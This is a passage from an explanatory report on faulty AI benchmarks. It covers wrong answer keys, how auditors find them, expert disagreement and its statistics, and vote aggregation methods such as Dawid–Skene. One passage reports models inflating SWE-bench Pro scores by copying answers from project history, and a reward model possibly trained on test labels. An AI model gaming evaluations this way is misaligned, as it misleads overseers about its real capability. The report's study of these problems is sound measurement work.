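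OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but audited that too and withdrew its recommendation a few months later. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the audit. An automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a human researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them faulty (27.4 percent of all public tasks). Five experienced developers reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 faulty (34.1 percent). In one faulty task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

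The two reviews agreed on 74 percent of tasks. But both found most tasks faulty, so they would have agreed on about 65 percent even if the faulty labels in each had been assigned at random. The audit is therefore good evidence that many tasks are faulty, but weaker evidence about any particular one.

The best models had scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, although the highest possible score should be 73 percent if 27 percent of the tasks reject correct work. Some tests inflated scores by passing incomplete solutions. Some models also scored higher because they had copied the answer from a project's history, as the analytics firm Artificial Analysis discovered.

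Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026. After the change, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the test, but Artificial Analysis had rejected it first. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also uses scores on such tests in its safety assessments before a release.

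### How auditors find errors

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have other experts solve the questions. GPQA Diamond, a subset of a graduate-level science test, includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly. When Land and Bikel later searched several benchmarks for wrong keys, their method flagged 4 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions they examined. On one set of chat replies, it flagged 32 percent. A language model had created the wrong options in that set by inserting errors, and people had checked the results. The comparison is rough because the method is less reliable on questions that strong models can't answer, but it suggests that independent solving catches errors that a reviewer can miss when reading the author's solution.

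Solving a FrontierMath problem takes hours, so auditors use models to decide where experts should look first. If every strong model disagrees with the key, the question is very hard, the wording is faulty or the key is wrong. The key is often wrong in such cases. Guo looked at the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that most were mislabelled. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard item a test builder would want.

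Unanimous disagreement misses wrong keys that a few weak models match by luck. Land and Bikel therefore use item response theory, a method that designers of school examinations developed to measure pupils and questions together. It estimates the chance that a model of ability θ gives the recorded answer to a question:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of matching the key is close to c for a very weak model and close to d for a very strong one. If the key is right, d should be near 1 even for a hard question, because a strong enough model will find the answer. But d should be near 0 when the key is wrong, because better models are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

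Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions on which better models generally did better. They then fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d = 0 fit the models' answers better. For example, if a quarter of the weakest models match the key on a four-option question, as they would by guessing, but almost none of the strongest do, the curve with d = 1 fits badly because it can't fall as ability rises.

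They applied the method to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, and it flagged 874 questions. Of the 200 with the strongest signal, 95 percent had a wrong key. Of all 874, 81 percent had a wrong or disputable key, compared with 3 percent of the questions it didn't flag. Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, and 91.5 percent of its top 200 had a wrong key. The method was less accurate with fewer models. Of its top 100 questions, 98 percent had a wrong key with all 114 models, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with seven.

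Checking so many questions by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind these percentages after reading other strong models' arguments. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and got almost the same ranking of questions, but they acknowledge that the remaining models may share its biases. The method can also flag a correct key if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for someone to review the question.

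Benchmark builders had often copied the errors in the flagged questions from older tests. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had spread to newer benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Agreement with wrong keys can also reveal that a model has trained on the test. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78 percent of the flagged keys on preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. It may have trained on the labels or overfitted to these tests in some other way, but its training data are not public.

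Low stated confidence from a model may help auditors find badly worded questions. After auditors repaired faulty wording in Humanity's Last Exam, models reported 2 to 11 points more confidence in their answers to those questions. Across all the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's confidence was much closer to its recorded accuracy after the repairs than before, so a confident answer that disagrees with the key is also worth checking.

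### Auditing only the failures

Checking the questions that strong models fail is an efficient way to find errors, but it gives a misleading picture of the whole test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys, and a model's true score is 80 percent. The model answers 750 of the 900 questions with correct keys correctly. On the other 100, it gives the right answer to 50, makes the same mistake as the key on 40 and makes a different mistake on 10. It is therefore marked correct on 790 questions, and its recorded score is 79 percent.

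The model fails 210 of the test's 1,000 questions, and 60 of those 210 have wrong keys. An auditor who checks only the failed questions will find an error rate of 29 percent, although the rate for the whole test is 10 percent. Correcting the 60 keys gives the model credit for 50 right answers and raises its score from 79 to 84 percent. But another 40 of its answers are wrong and still marked correct because they match wrong keys. Its true score is 80 percent, so the partial correction increases the error from one point to four.

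The same thing happened on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where Guo's full correction raised the best model's score by only 1 point. The score rose by 8 points when Guo added the correct labels but still accepted the original ones, so answers that matched wrong labels still counted as correct.

OpenAI's figure of 59.4 percent also covers only problems that o3 had struggled with. If all the other problems in SWE-bench Verified were sound, the rate for the whole test would be 16.4 percent. The audit was unlikely to find tests that let broken programs through, because o3 could have passed those consistently. Similarly, the physicists who audited apparent failures on physics tests didn't check whether any of the passes were undeserved.

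Auditing only the questions that one model failed can also skew comparisons between models. That model benefits from the correction of every wrong key that had counted against it, while another model benefits only on questions that both failed. Auditors can reduce both problems by adding a random sample of the questions that models pass, which also lets them estimate the error rate for the whole test.

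### When models help with the audit

OpenAI's page about SWE-bench Pro says that flaws in a test are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect prompts, tests and solutions in depth. But in both audits that report separate figures, human reviewers found more faults than the AI-assisted process. The counts on SWE-bench Pro were 249 for the human reviewers and 200 for the AI-assisted process. On FrontierMath, the share of problems found to have errors rose from about a third after the AI-assisted process to 42 percent after human review, though the first figure counted only fatal errors.

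Guo tested how many wrong labels models miss by asking Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to flag mislabelled images, counting an image only if both flagged it. On images that other models had misclassified, the pair caught 68 percent of the wrong labels. They did far worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier misclassified them. A human annotator found 14 wrong labels among the 140 ImageNet-A images that the annotator could judge, and the two models caught one of them.

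People who see a model's suggestion may also defer to it. In *ReImageNet*, the more recent relabelling of ImageNet, seven trained annotators worked with suggestions from models. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise on difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time and rejected it otherwise. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, but they warn that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

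The new labels raised the scores of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points and those of conventional classifiers by at most 1.2. Conventional classifiers may have gained less because they had learned some mistakes from ImageNet's original labels. But the gains would look much the same if annotators had favored the language models' suggestions. It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if annotators wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's.

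### Faulty questions and wrong answers

The audits count different things as errors, so their percentages can't be compared directly. FutureHouse counted answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research. Zhai and colleagues also revised questions whose only fault was in the explanation. OpenAI's engineers counted tests that rejected working programs, even though the original fix for each problem was usually sound.

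A faulty question also affects scores differently from a wrong key, because the recorded answer may be correct for the question the author intended. One public FrontierMath problem had a wording error, and several models gave the right answer to the problem as written. A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect molecular masses that made its conditions contradictory, so it had no correct answer until the auditors replaced the masses.

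If only the key is wrong, evaluators can correct it and re-mark the existing answers. If they change a question's wording, they need to run the models again, because the old answers were to a different question.

If evaluators keep the 689 undecided questions in Humanity's Last Exam, models may lose points for correct answers. If evaluators drop them, the exam will have far fewer questions in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the auditors could seldom settle the answer, and its scores will be a weaker measure of performance in those subjects.

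## When experts disagree

Auditors could settle most mathematics and science questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but much professional work has no answer that a specialist can look up or derive. One doctor may pass and another fail the same reply to a patient. Evaluators can still measure how often such experts agree, and that rate limits what anyone can learn by comparing a model, or an LLM judge, with the experts.

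### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who pass most answers will often agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two experts mark 2,000 answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time. Each expert correctly judges 85 percent of the right answers and 85 percent of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent.

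| | Expert 2 passes | Expert 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 passes | 1,165 | 255 | 1,420 |
| Expert 1 fails | 255 | 325 | 580 |
| Total | 1,420 | 580 | 2,000 |

The experts agree on 1,490 answers, or 74.5 percent. Each passes 71 percent of the answers. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass 50.4 percent (0.71²) and both fail 8.4 percent (0.29²), so the expected agreement is 58.8 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.745 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.38.

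If the model were right only half the time, the same experts would still agree on 74.5 percent of answers, but expected agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.49. On a widely used scale, their agreement would go from "fair" to "moderate" although their skill had not changed. The same effect appears in *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), where raters judged search results for engineering drawings. One pair agreed on 76.7 percent of items and another on 77.2 percent, but their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. If both raters pass everything, expected agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined.

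Kappa measures how consistent raters are with each other, so raters who share a misunderstanding can still get a perfect score. *TripleGrader* (2026), a platform for grading facts extracted from text, reports kappa but does not use it to decide which facts enter a benchmark.

### The ceiling on agreement with experts

A judge that was always right would agree with either of these experts on only 85 percent of answers, because the expert is wrong about the other 15 percent. A judge that repeated all of the expert's mistakes and got another 5 percent of answers wrong would score higher, agreeing with the expert on 95 percent of answers while being right on only 80 percent.

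If an expert is right 85 percent of the time and a judge agrees with that expert 85 percent of the time, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent. Even at 70 percent accuracy, the judge would agree with the expert more often than the two experts agree with each other. Comparing the judge with the second expert would reveal the mistakes it copied from the first if the experts err independently, but not if they learned the same mistaken rule.

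Researchers nevertheless often treat agreement between experts as the standard for a judge to meet. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of training, the kappas between experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, similar to the 0.58 in the empathy study. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so the researchers used only the model's scores from then on. This result supports replacing one of the experts with the model, but it does not show that the model's scores or the experts' scores are correct.

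If a system only has to agree with experts as often as they agree with each other, the test is easiest to pass where the experts' labels are least reliable. For *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts reviewed 75 add-ons for medical research agents and put only 28 of them in the same category (kappa 0.27). *MedSkillAudit* calls this level of agreement a "realistic reference ceiling" and suggests that a system with a similar level of disagreement could credibly do the first round of review.

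Dropping the items that divide experts makes a judge look better. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four experts split two to two on 26 of 190 items. The judge matched the majority on 78 percent of the remaining 164, which were probably easier to judge.

### Doctors on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades whether a reply meets each criterion for its conversation. OpenAI also had physicians do some of this grading, to check GPT-4.1's.

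Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts. Usually two physicians judged each reply against a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Since they passed 77 percent of replies, that rate of disagreement gives a kappa of about 0.36. If every case had one correct verdict and the physicians erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 87 percent of the time. If they shared some mistakes, their accuracy would be lower, because shared mistakes don't cause disagreement.

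Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8 percent, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and differences between physicians for only 2.4 percent. A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the splits, since dropping the votes of seven outliers reduced the split rate by 0.06 percentage points.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas think GPT-4.1's grading score mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness of the model. They may be right, but a grader with serious faults could get the same score.

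A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, and physicians wrote scoring criteria for each case, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beats doctors who have unlimited time and web access. A model can beat doctors on this test by meeting more of the criteria than they do. Whether patients would be better off depends on whether the criteria are right. A doctor who departs from them for a good reason still loses points.

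### Professional work on GDPval and MKA

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

GDPval records a verdict H as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, so it counts as half when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie. The experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time by this measure, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance, and two graders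 who picked winners by tossing coins would average 50 percent.

Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Their verdicts are therefore least consistent in close contests with the best models, where evaluators most need them. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in about 23 percent of their ratings.

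In later evaluations, researchers have tried to rely less on expert comparisons. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a language model as the judge on GDPval tasks. When three such judges were compared, each pair agreed 72 to 77 percent of the time. Language models may share mistakes, so this agreement does not show that they judge better than the experts.

In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind split each of 200 professional tasks into an average of 71 criteria, many of which specify an exact value or a required field. Three experts graded work on 50 of the tasks and agreed on 99.8 percent of verdicts. An LLM judge agreed with them on 96.2 percent. Chance would have produced 57.6 percent agreement, so the judge's kappa was 0.91. If the experts' majority was always right, the judge's true positive rate, p, was about 0.98 and true negative rate, q, about 0.93.

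Experts agree more readily that a spreadsheet contains a specified total than that one report is better than another. But somebody must first decide what the total should be and which criteria matter. On MKA, one professional wrote the criteria for each task and another reviewed them. The 99.8 percent figure shows that experts apply these criteria consistently, but it does not measure how many professionals would have chosen the same ones.

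### Business judgement on EuroExec

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that are harder to reduce to such checks. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on. Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and local knowledge, and marked it against the question author's checklist. They also ranked the answers to each question by preference. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

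The two experts' preference rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.34, so they put about two thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order. The rankings implied by the checklist agreed somewhat more, at 0.43. Each expert's own rankings agreed more closely across the three methods, with values from 0.67 to 0.77.

Experts disagreed on single questions, but the overall ranking of the models was stable. About 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next, and the ten harshest graders ranked the models much as the ten most lenient did. Random disagreement would average out in this way, but a preference shared by all the experts would also produce a stable ranking. Small studies have too few scores for disagreement to average out. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, while the improvement being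 tested was 0.39 points.

On EuroExec, the best model, Fable 5, produced an acceptable answer to 56.9 percent of the questions, while experts' answers to a sample of 33 questions were acceptable 92.4 percent of the time. This comparison favours the experts, because they had written the checklists for the questions they answered and had revised those questions until another language model could satisfy no more than 60 percent of the checklist. However, graders also ranked the experts' answers first 74 percent of the time, and these rankings did not depend directly on the checklist.

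Arnal and colleagues then had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the same answers. Its rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings (Kendall's τ of 0.47 to 0.51) more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. It also exaggerated differences: the gap between the best and worst models' average scores was 1.82 points, compared with 1.10 for the experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to this exaggeration. But Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores without changing their order would not raise it.

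A simpler explanation is that the model's grades contain less random error than a single expert's. The same effect occurs with ordinary correlations. If two experts' scores correlate at only 0.36 because each set contains independent random error, a judge that recovered exactly the component the scores share would correlate with each expert at √0.36, or 0.6. That judge could still make any mistakes the experts share.

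### How unreliable labels hide a model's faults

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of mathematics lessons in four US school districts. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. Even so, the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the aspect of teaching.

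Hardy compared the raters with two groups of language models that read transcripts of the lessons. The first group, encoders, was trained on the human ratings. On every aspect, their scores correlated more strongly with a rater's (0.33 to 0.57) than two raters' scores did with each other, which made them better than human by the usual standard. The second group, GPT models, received only instructions, and their correlations were 0.04 to 0.12 on the four aspects they rated.

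Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between teachers, rather than the particular lesson or rater. For the quality of explanations, that share was 15 percent in the human ratings and zero in the encoders' ratings. Yet the encoders had predicted a rater's scores for explanations better than another rater did (0.46 against 0.27). Hardy suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but have little to do with good explanations.

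Unreliable labels can also make a good model look bad by lowering its correlation with human scores. To allow for this, Hardy divided the correlation between human and model scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.15, for example, an observed correlation of 0.12 implies an underlying one of 0.8. Hardy used scores from different lessons by the same teacher, so that quirks of a single lesson could not create false agreement. The GPT models' correlations stayed low after the correction, so noisy human labels did not explain their poor results. The encoders matched the human level on two of the four aspects but failed on explanations.

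The GPT models also rated Black teachers more harshly than white teachers whose teaching had the same estimated quality. This analysis can identify raters who are more biased than others, but it estimates quality from the ratings themselves, so a bias shared by all the raters would distort the estimate and go undetected.

### Disagreement as error or as information

In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat most variation between professionals' judgements as error. On this view, a patient's diagnosis should not depend on which doctor is on duty. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. When two diagnoses of the same slide conflict, at least one must be wrong, and a benchmark would probably gain little by preserving both.

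In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty reject the assumption that every item has one true label. They trace disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between people, so a split vote can reveal a problem with the item or the instructions. Plank (2022) similarly argues that "human label variation" is often genuine and that researchers should keep it when they build and test models. If seven out of ten physicians accept a reply, a benchmark that records all ten verdicts can distinguish a model that sided with the minority from one that made a plain mistake, while a benchmark with one answer per item counts both as wrong.

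If an evaluation keeps every rater's label, it also keeps any mistaken ones. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated scoring for student answers, treats each human rating as equally plausible. On one task, however, one rater scored the students' conclusions very differently from the others, and the researchers suspect that rater misapplied the standard.

HealthBench offers some evidence that medical disagreement arises more from incomplete or ambiguous questions than from uncertain medical knowledge. In a separate exercise, physicians had identified which questions had each problem. The split rate was 28.0 percent where information was missing or unclear, 13.4 percent where medical knowledge was uncertain, and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Fuller questions might therefore prevent some disagreement, but much would remain, since the type of uncertainty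 explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

Experts may disagree on a professional question because one of them has made a mistake or because more than one answer is reasonable, and the same question can involve both. If a German company's restructuring plan omits a legally required consultation with its works council, an expert who approves the plan has made a mistake. If two plans are both lawful but differ in how much risk they take, experts may have good reasons to prefer different ones, and accepting only one answer as correct would penalise sound advice. One way to separate these cases is to give the experts any missing facts and each other's reasons, then ask them again. This should reduce mistakes while leaving considered differences in place. However, some experts may defer to a confident colleague, which makes agreement after the discussion weaker evidence that the answer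 is correct.

### Checks that do not rest on opinion

Some evaluations can avoid expert disagreement by testing what an answer achieves. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that education researchers rely too heavily on kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, to decide whether labels are good enough, and that they should also ask whether the labels are valid and help students learn. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) reports that the average scores models give to teaching align with students' learning outcomes, which is evidence that agreement between raters could not provide.

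Using outcomes as ground truth also has problems. A pupil's progress depends on much besides the teacher, and *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) notes that estimates of a teacher's effect from test-score gains are unstable from year to year. Medical outcomes can take years to appear, and by then the model under test will be obsolete.

Running a program gives a faster answer, but only about what the tests cover, and the audits of SWE-bench found many tests that rejected working code. PhysicianBench, which InclusionMed describes, combines automated checks with expert criteria. Agents complete 100 tasks in electronic health records. Programs then inspect the state of the records, and graders use written criteria to assess the reasoning and documentation. A program can confirm that a prescription is in the record, but deciding whether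 the patient should have it still requires medical judgement.

Mathematics comes closest to removing opinion from the check. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step and confirm that the proof is valid for the statement as written. People still have to confirm that the statement and the definitions it relies on express the theorem they meant, because a mistake in a definition could turn it into a different theorem. For a long proof, this takes experts much less work than reading every step.

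## What several raters per item can and cannot repair

Evaluators usually handle disagreement between raters by collecting three to five labels for each item and keeping the most common one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority is right more often than a single voter if every voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

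If each of three raters is right with probability c, their majority is right with probability c³ + 3c²(1 − c), the chance that all three or exactly two are right. When each rater is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time with three raters and 84 percent with five. Voting lowers accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time with three raters and 32 percent with five.

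When raters mark a model's answers, Condorcet's condition has to hold for both p and q. Model A's raters judged 80.5 percent of its answers correctly, but they caught only 40 percent of the wrong ones. A majority vote of five independent raters would approve 97 percent of the right answers and catch only 32 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 876 right and 68 wrong ones would pass, raising A's score from 82.5 percent to about 94, above the true 90. With more raters, the score would approach 100.

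Model B's score would rise from 88 to 98 percent with five votes, so the weaker model would stay ahead. Three votes would put Model A at 91 percent, very close to the truth, but only because the two kinds of mistake happen to nearly cancel out.

A few votes may not improve a score even when both accuracies are above one half. The rater in the first example (p = 0.90, q = 0.70) gave a model 78 percent when its true score was 80. Five such raters would give it 82.6 percent and nine would give it 81.9. Voting removes mistakes on right answers faster than mistakes on wrong answers, so the score rises above the true value before falling back toward it.

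### Raters who err together

These figures are based on the assumption that every wrong answer is equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that every rater catches the same 40 of Model A's 100 wrong answers and misses the other 60. Five or fifty raters would then catch 40 percent, the same as one rater. Dorner and Hardt also give this extreme case, noting that a majority vote has no benefit if raters are certain to be right on some items and certain to be wrong on the rest.

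Most labels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A formula from survey statistics puts a number on it. Record a 1 whenever a rater is wrong and a 0 whenever the rater is right, and let φ be the average correlation between two raters' records. Then k raters are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but if any two raters' votes have correlation φ, it divides the variance only by k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). If φ is 0.2, five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent votes and twenty to 4.2. Adding more raters never raises this number above 1/φ, or 5.

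*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. The majority label from 100 people served as the truth for each pair. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8 percent). In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

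Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison is biased in people's favor because the human majority's label was treated as the correct answer, so an error that most people shared would not be counted as a mistake.

The number of effective votes measures how much the extra labels add, not how good the labels are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of LLM judges on 400 pairs of replies with known winners. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together counted as only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93 percent of the time. Five small open models counted as 2.8 effective votes, and their majority was right 71 percent of the time. The frontier models made few mistakes, but they tended to make the same ones, even though they came from three different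 companies.

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence also makes a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of the test, with ten votes on each pair. The difference between the better and worse replies was statistically significant in 79 percent of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation. Likewise, having ten people label each of 100 items is not equivalent to running a test with 1,000 items.

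### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is from the labels alone, without an answer key. Suppose five raters mark six answers as right (✓) or wrong (✗):

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
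| Ben | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Cleo | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Dan | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Eva | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Majority | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

A simplified version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Guess the labels. The majority vote will do as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from the guess. Cleo matches it on all six answers, Ana and Ben on five, Dan and Eva on three. Adding one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to each record, so that six answers can't make anyone look infallible, gives Cleo 87.5 percent, Ana and Ben 75 percent, and Dan and Eva 50 percent.
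3. Reweight the votes. A rater with accuracy c multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by c/(1 − c), which is 7 for Cleo, 3 for Ana and Ben, and 1 for Dan and Eva, whose votes now count for nothing. On answer 6, Ana and Ben's ✗ has a weight of 3 × 3 = 9 against 7 for ✓. The guess changes to ✗, with a probability of 9/16, or 56 percent.
4. Repeat. Ana and Ben now match the guess on all six answers, Cleo on five, and Dan and Eva on only two. The new weights on answer 6 are 49 for ✗ and about 1.1 for ✓, so the probability of ✗ rises to 98 percent. Another round changes no labels, and the algorithm stops.

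The full method keeps the probabilities from one round to the next instead of rounding them to a firm guess. It also estimates separate rates p and q for each rater, so it can tell a lenient rater from a careless one. If b is the share of right answers, then for each answer

P(right) ∝ b × (p for each rater who passed it) × (1 − p for each rater who failed it),

P(wrong) ∝ (1 − b) × (1 − q for each rater who passed it) × (q for each rater who failed it).

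The next round sets b to the average of P(right) over all the answers. It sets each rater's p to the share of right answers that the rater passed, weighting each answer by its P(right). It calculates q the same way for wrong answers, weighting each by 1 − P(right).

If the raters are independent, the algorithm can succeed where voting fails. Model A's raters pass 85 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, so a majority passes most answers of both kinds. But right and wrong answers produce different mixtures of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits. Given enough answers, the algorithm can in principle estimate both pass rates from these splits and recover the true score of 90 percent.

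### When it trusts the wrong raters

Suppose that Cleo, Dan and Eva were right about answer 6, and that Ana and Ben share a misconception. The table of labels is the same, so the algorithm still overturns the majority with 98 percent confidence, even though the majority is now correct. Its only evidence that Ana is reliable is that other raters agree with her. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels".

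The algorithm depends on what *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption, that once the true label is known, one rater's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Model A's 60 wrong answers that fool everybody violate this assumption, because all five raters pass them just as they would pass a plainly right answer. In this case, a majority vote would give Model A 93.6 percent. Dawid–Skene would give it about 96 percent, which is further from the truth, because it would still pass those 60 wrong answers while restoring right answers that the majority had failed by chance.

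Allowing for difficult items doesn't solve the problem. GLAD, a later method that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). An item that misleads able raters has a negative β, but it produces the same pattern of labels as an easy item with the opposite answer, so no one can tell the two apart from the labels alone.

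On Kohli's MNLI sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a plain majority vote. Even when Kohli used the true labels to weight each model by its accuracy, the result was only 72.2 percent. On another of the datasets, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5 percent against 88.7.

Weighting can help much more when the problem is a few bad raters. It contributed to the gains on He and colleagues' biomedical abstracts, but only after the researchers had removed the weakest raters, so the algorithm did not have to identify reliable raters from agreement alone.

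### Stable rankings

An evaluator may care less about individual labels than about whether a different group of raters would rank the models in the same order. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid–Skene for this purpose by giving each answer partial credit equal to its probability of being right. After the first round above, answer 6 would earn 0.44 of a point. A majority vote would give it a full point, and rounding that probability would give it none. If a rater drops out, the credit shifts a little instead of jumping from 1 to 0.

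Bonagiri and colleagues tested the stability of model rankings by removing raters at random and ranking the models again. On MT-Bench, 65 people had judged replies from six models and were unanimous on only 17 percent of them. The standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid–Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL, so the improvement was modest.

On two other datasets, all three methods ranked the systems in the same order every time. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to high agreement between raters, but each dataset had only two systems, whose scores were far apart. On a fourth dataset, with two raters and 39 medical summaries, STABLEVAL was less stable than a majority vote (0.59 against 0.50).

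In simulations with known true scores, Dawid–Skene estimated those scores most accurately in every setting. STABLEVAL usually beat a majority vote, most clearly when many raters were adversarial. With only three labels per item, though, STABLEVAL had a larger mean squared error than the majority vote (0.0057 against 0.0048), and many evaluations collect three or fewer.

Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Dawid–Skene, assumes that raters make mistakes independently and may fail when raters share a bias, such as a preference for Model B's writing.

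### One label on each of many items

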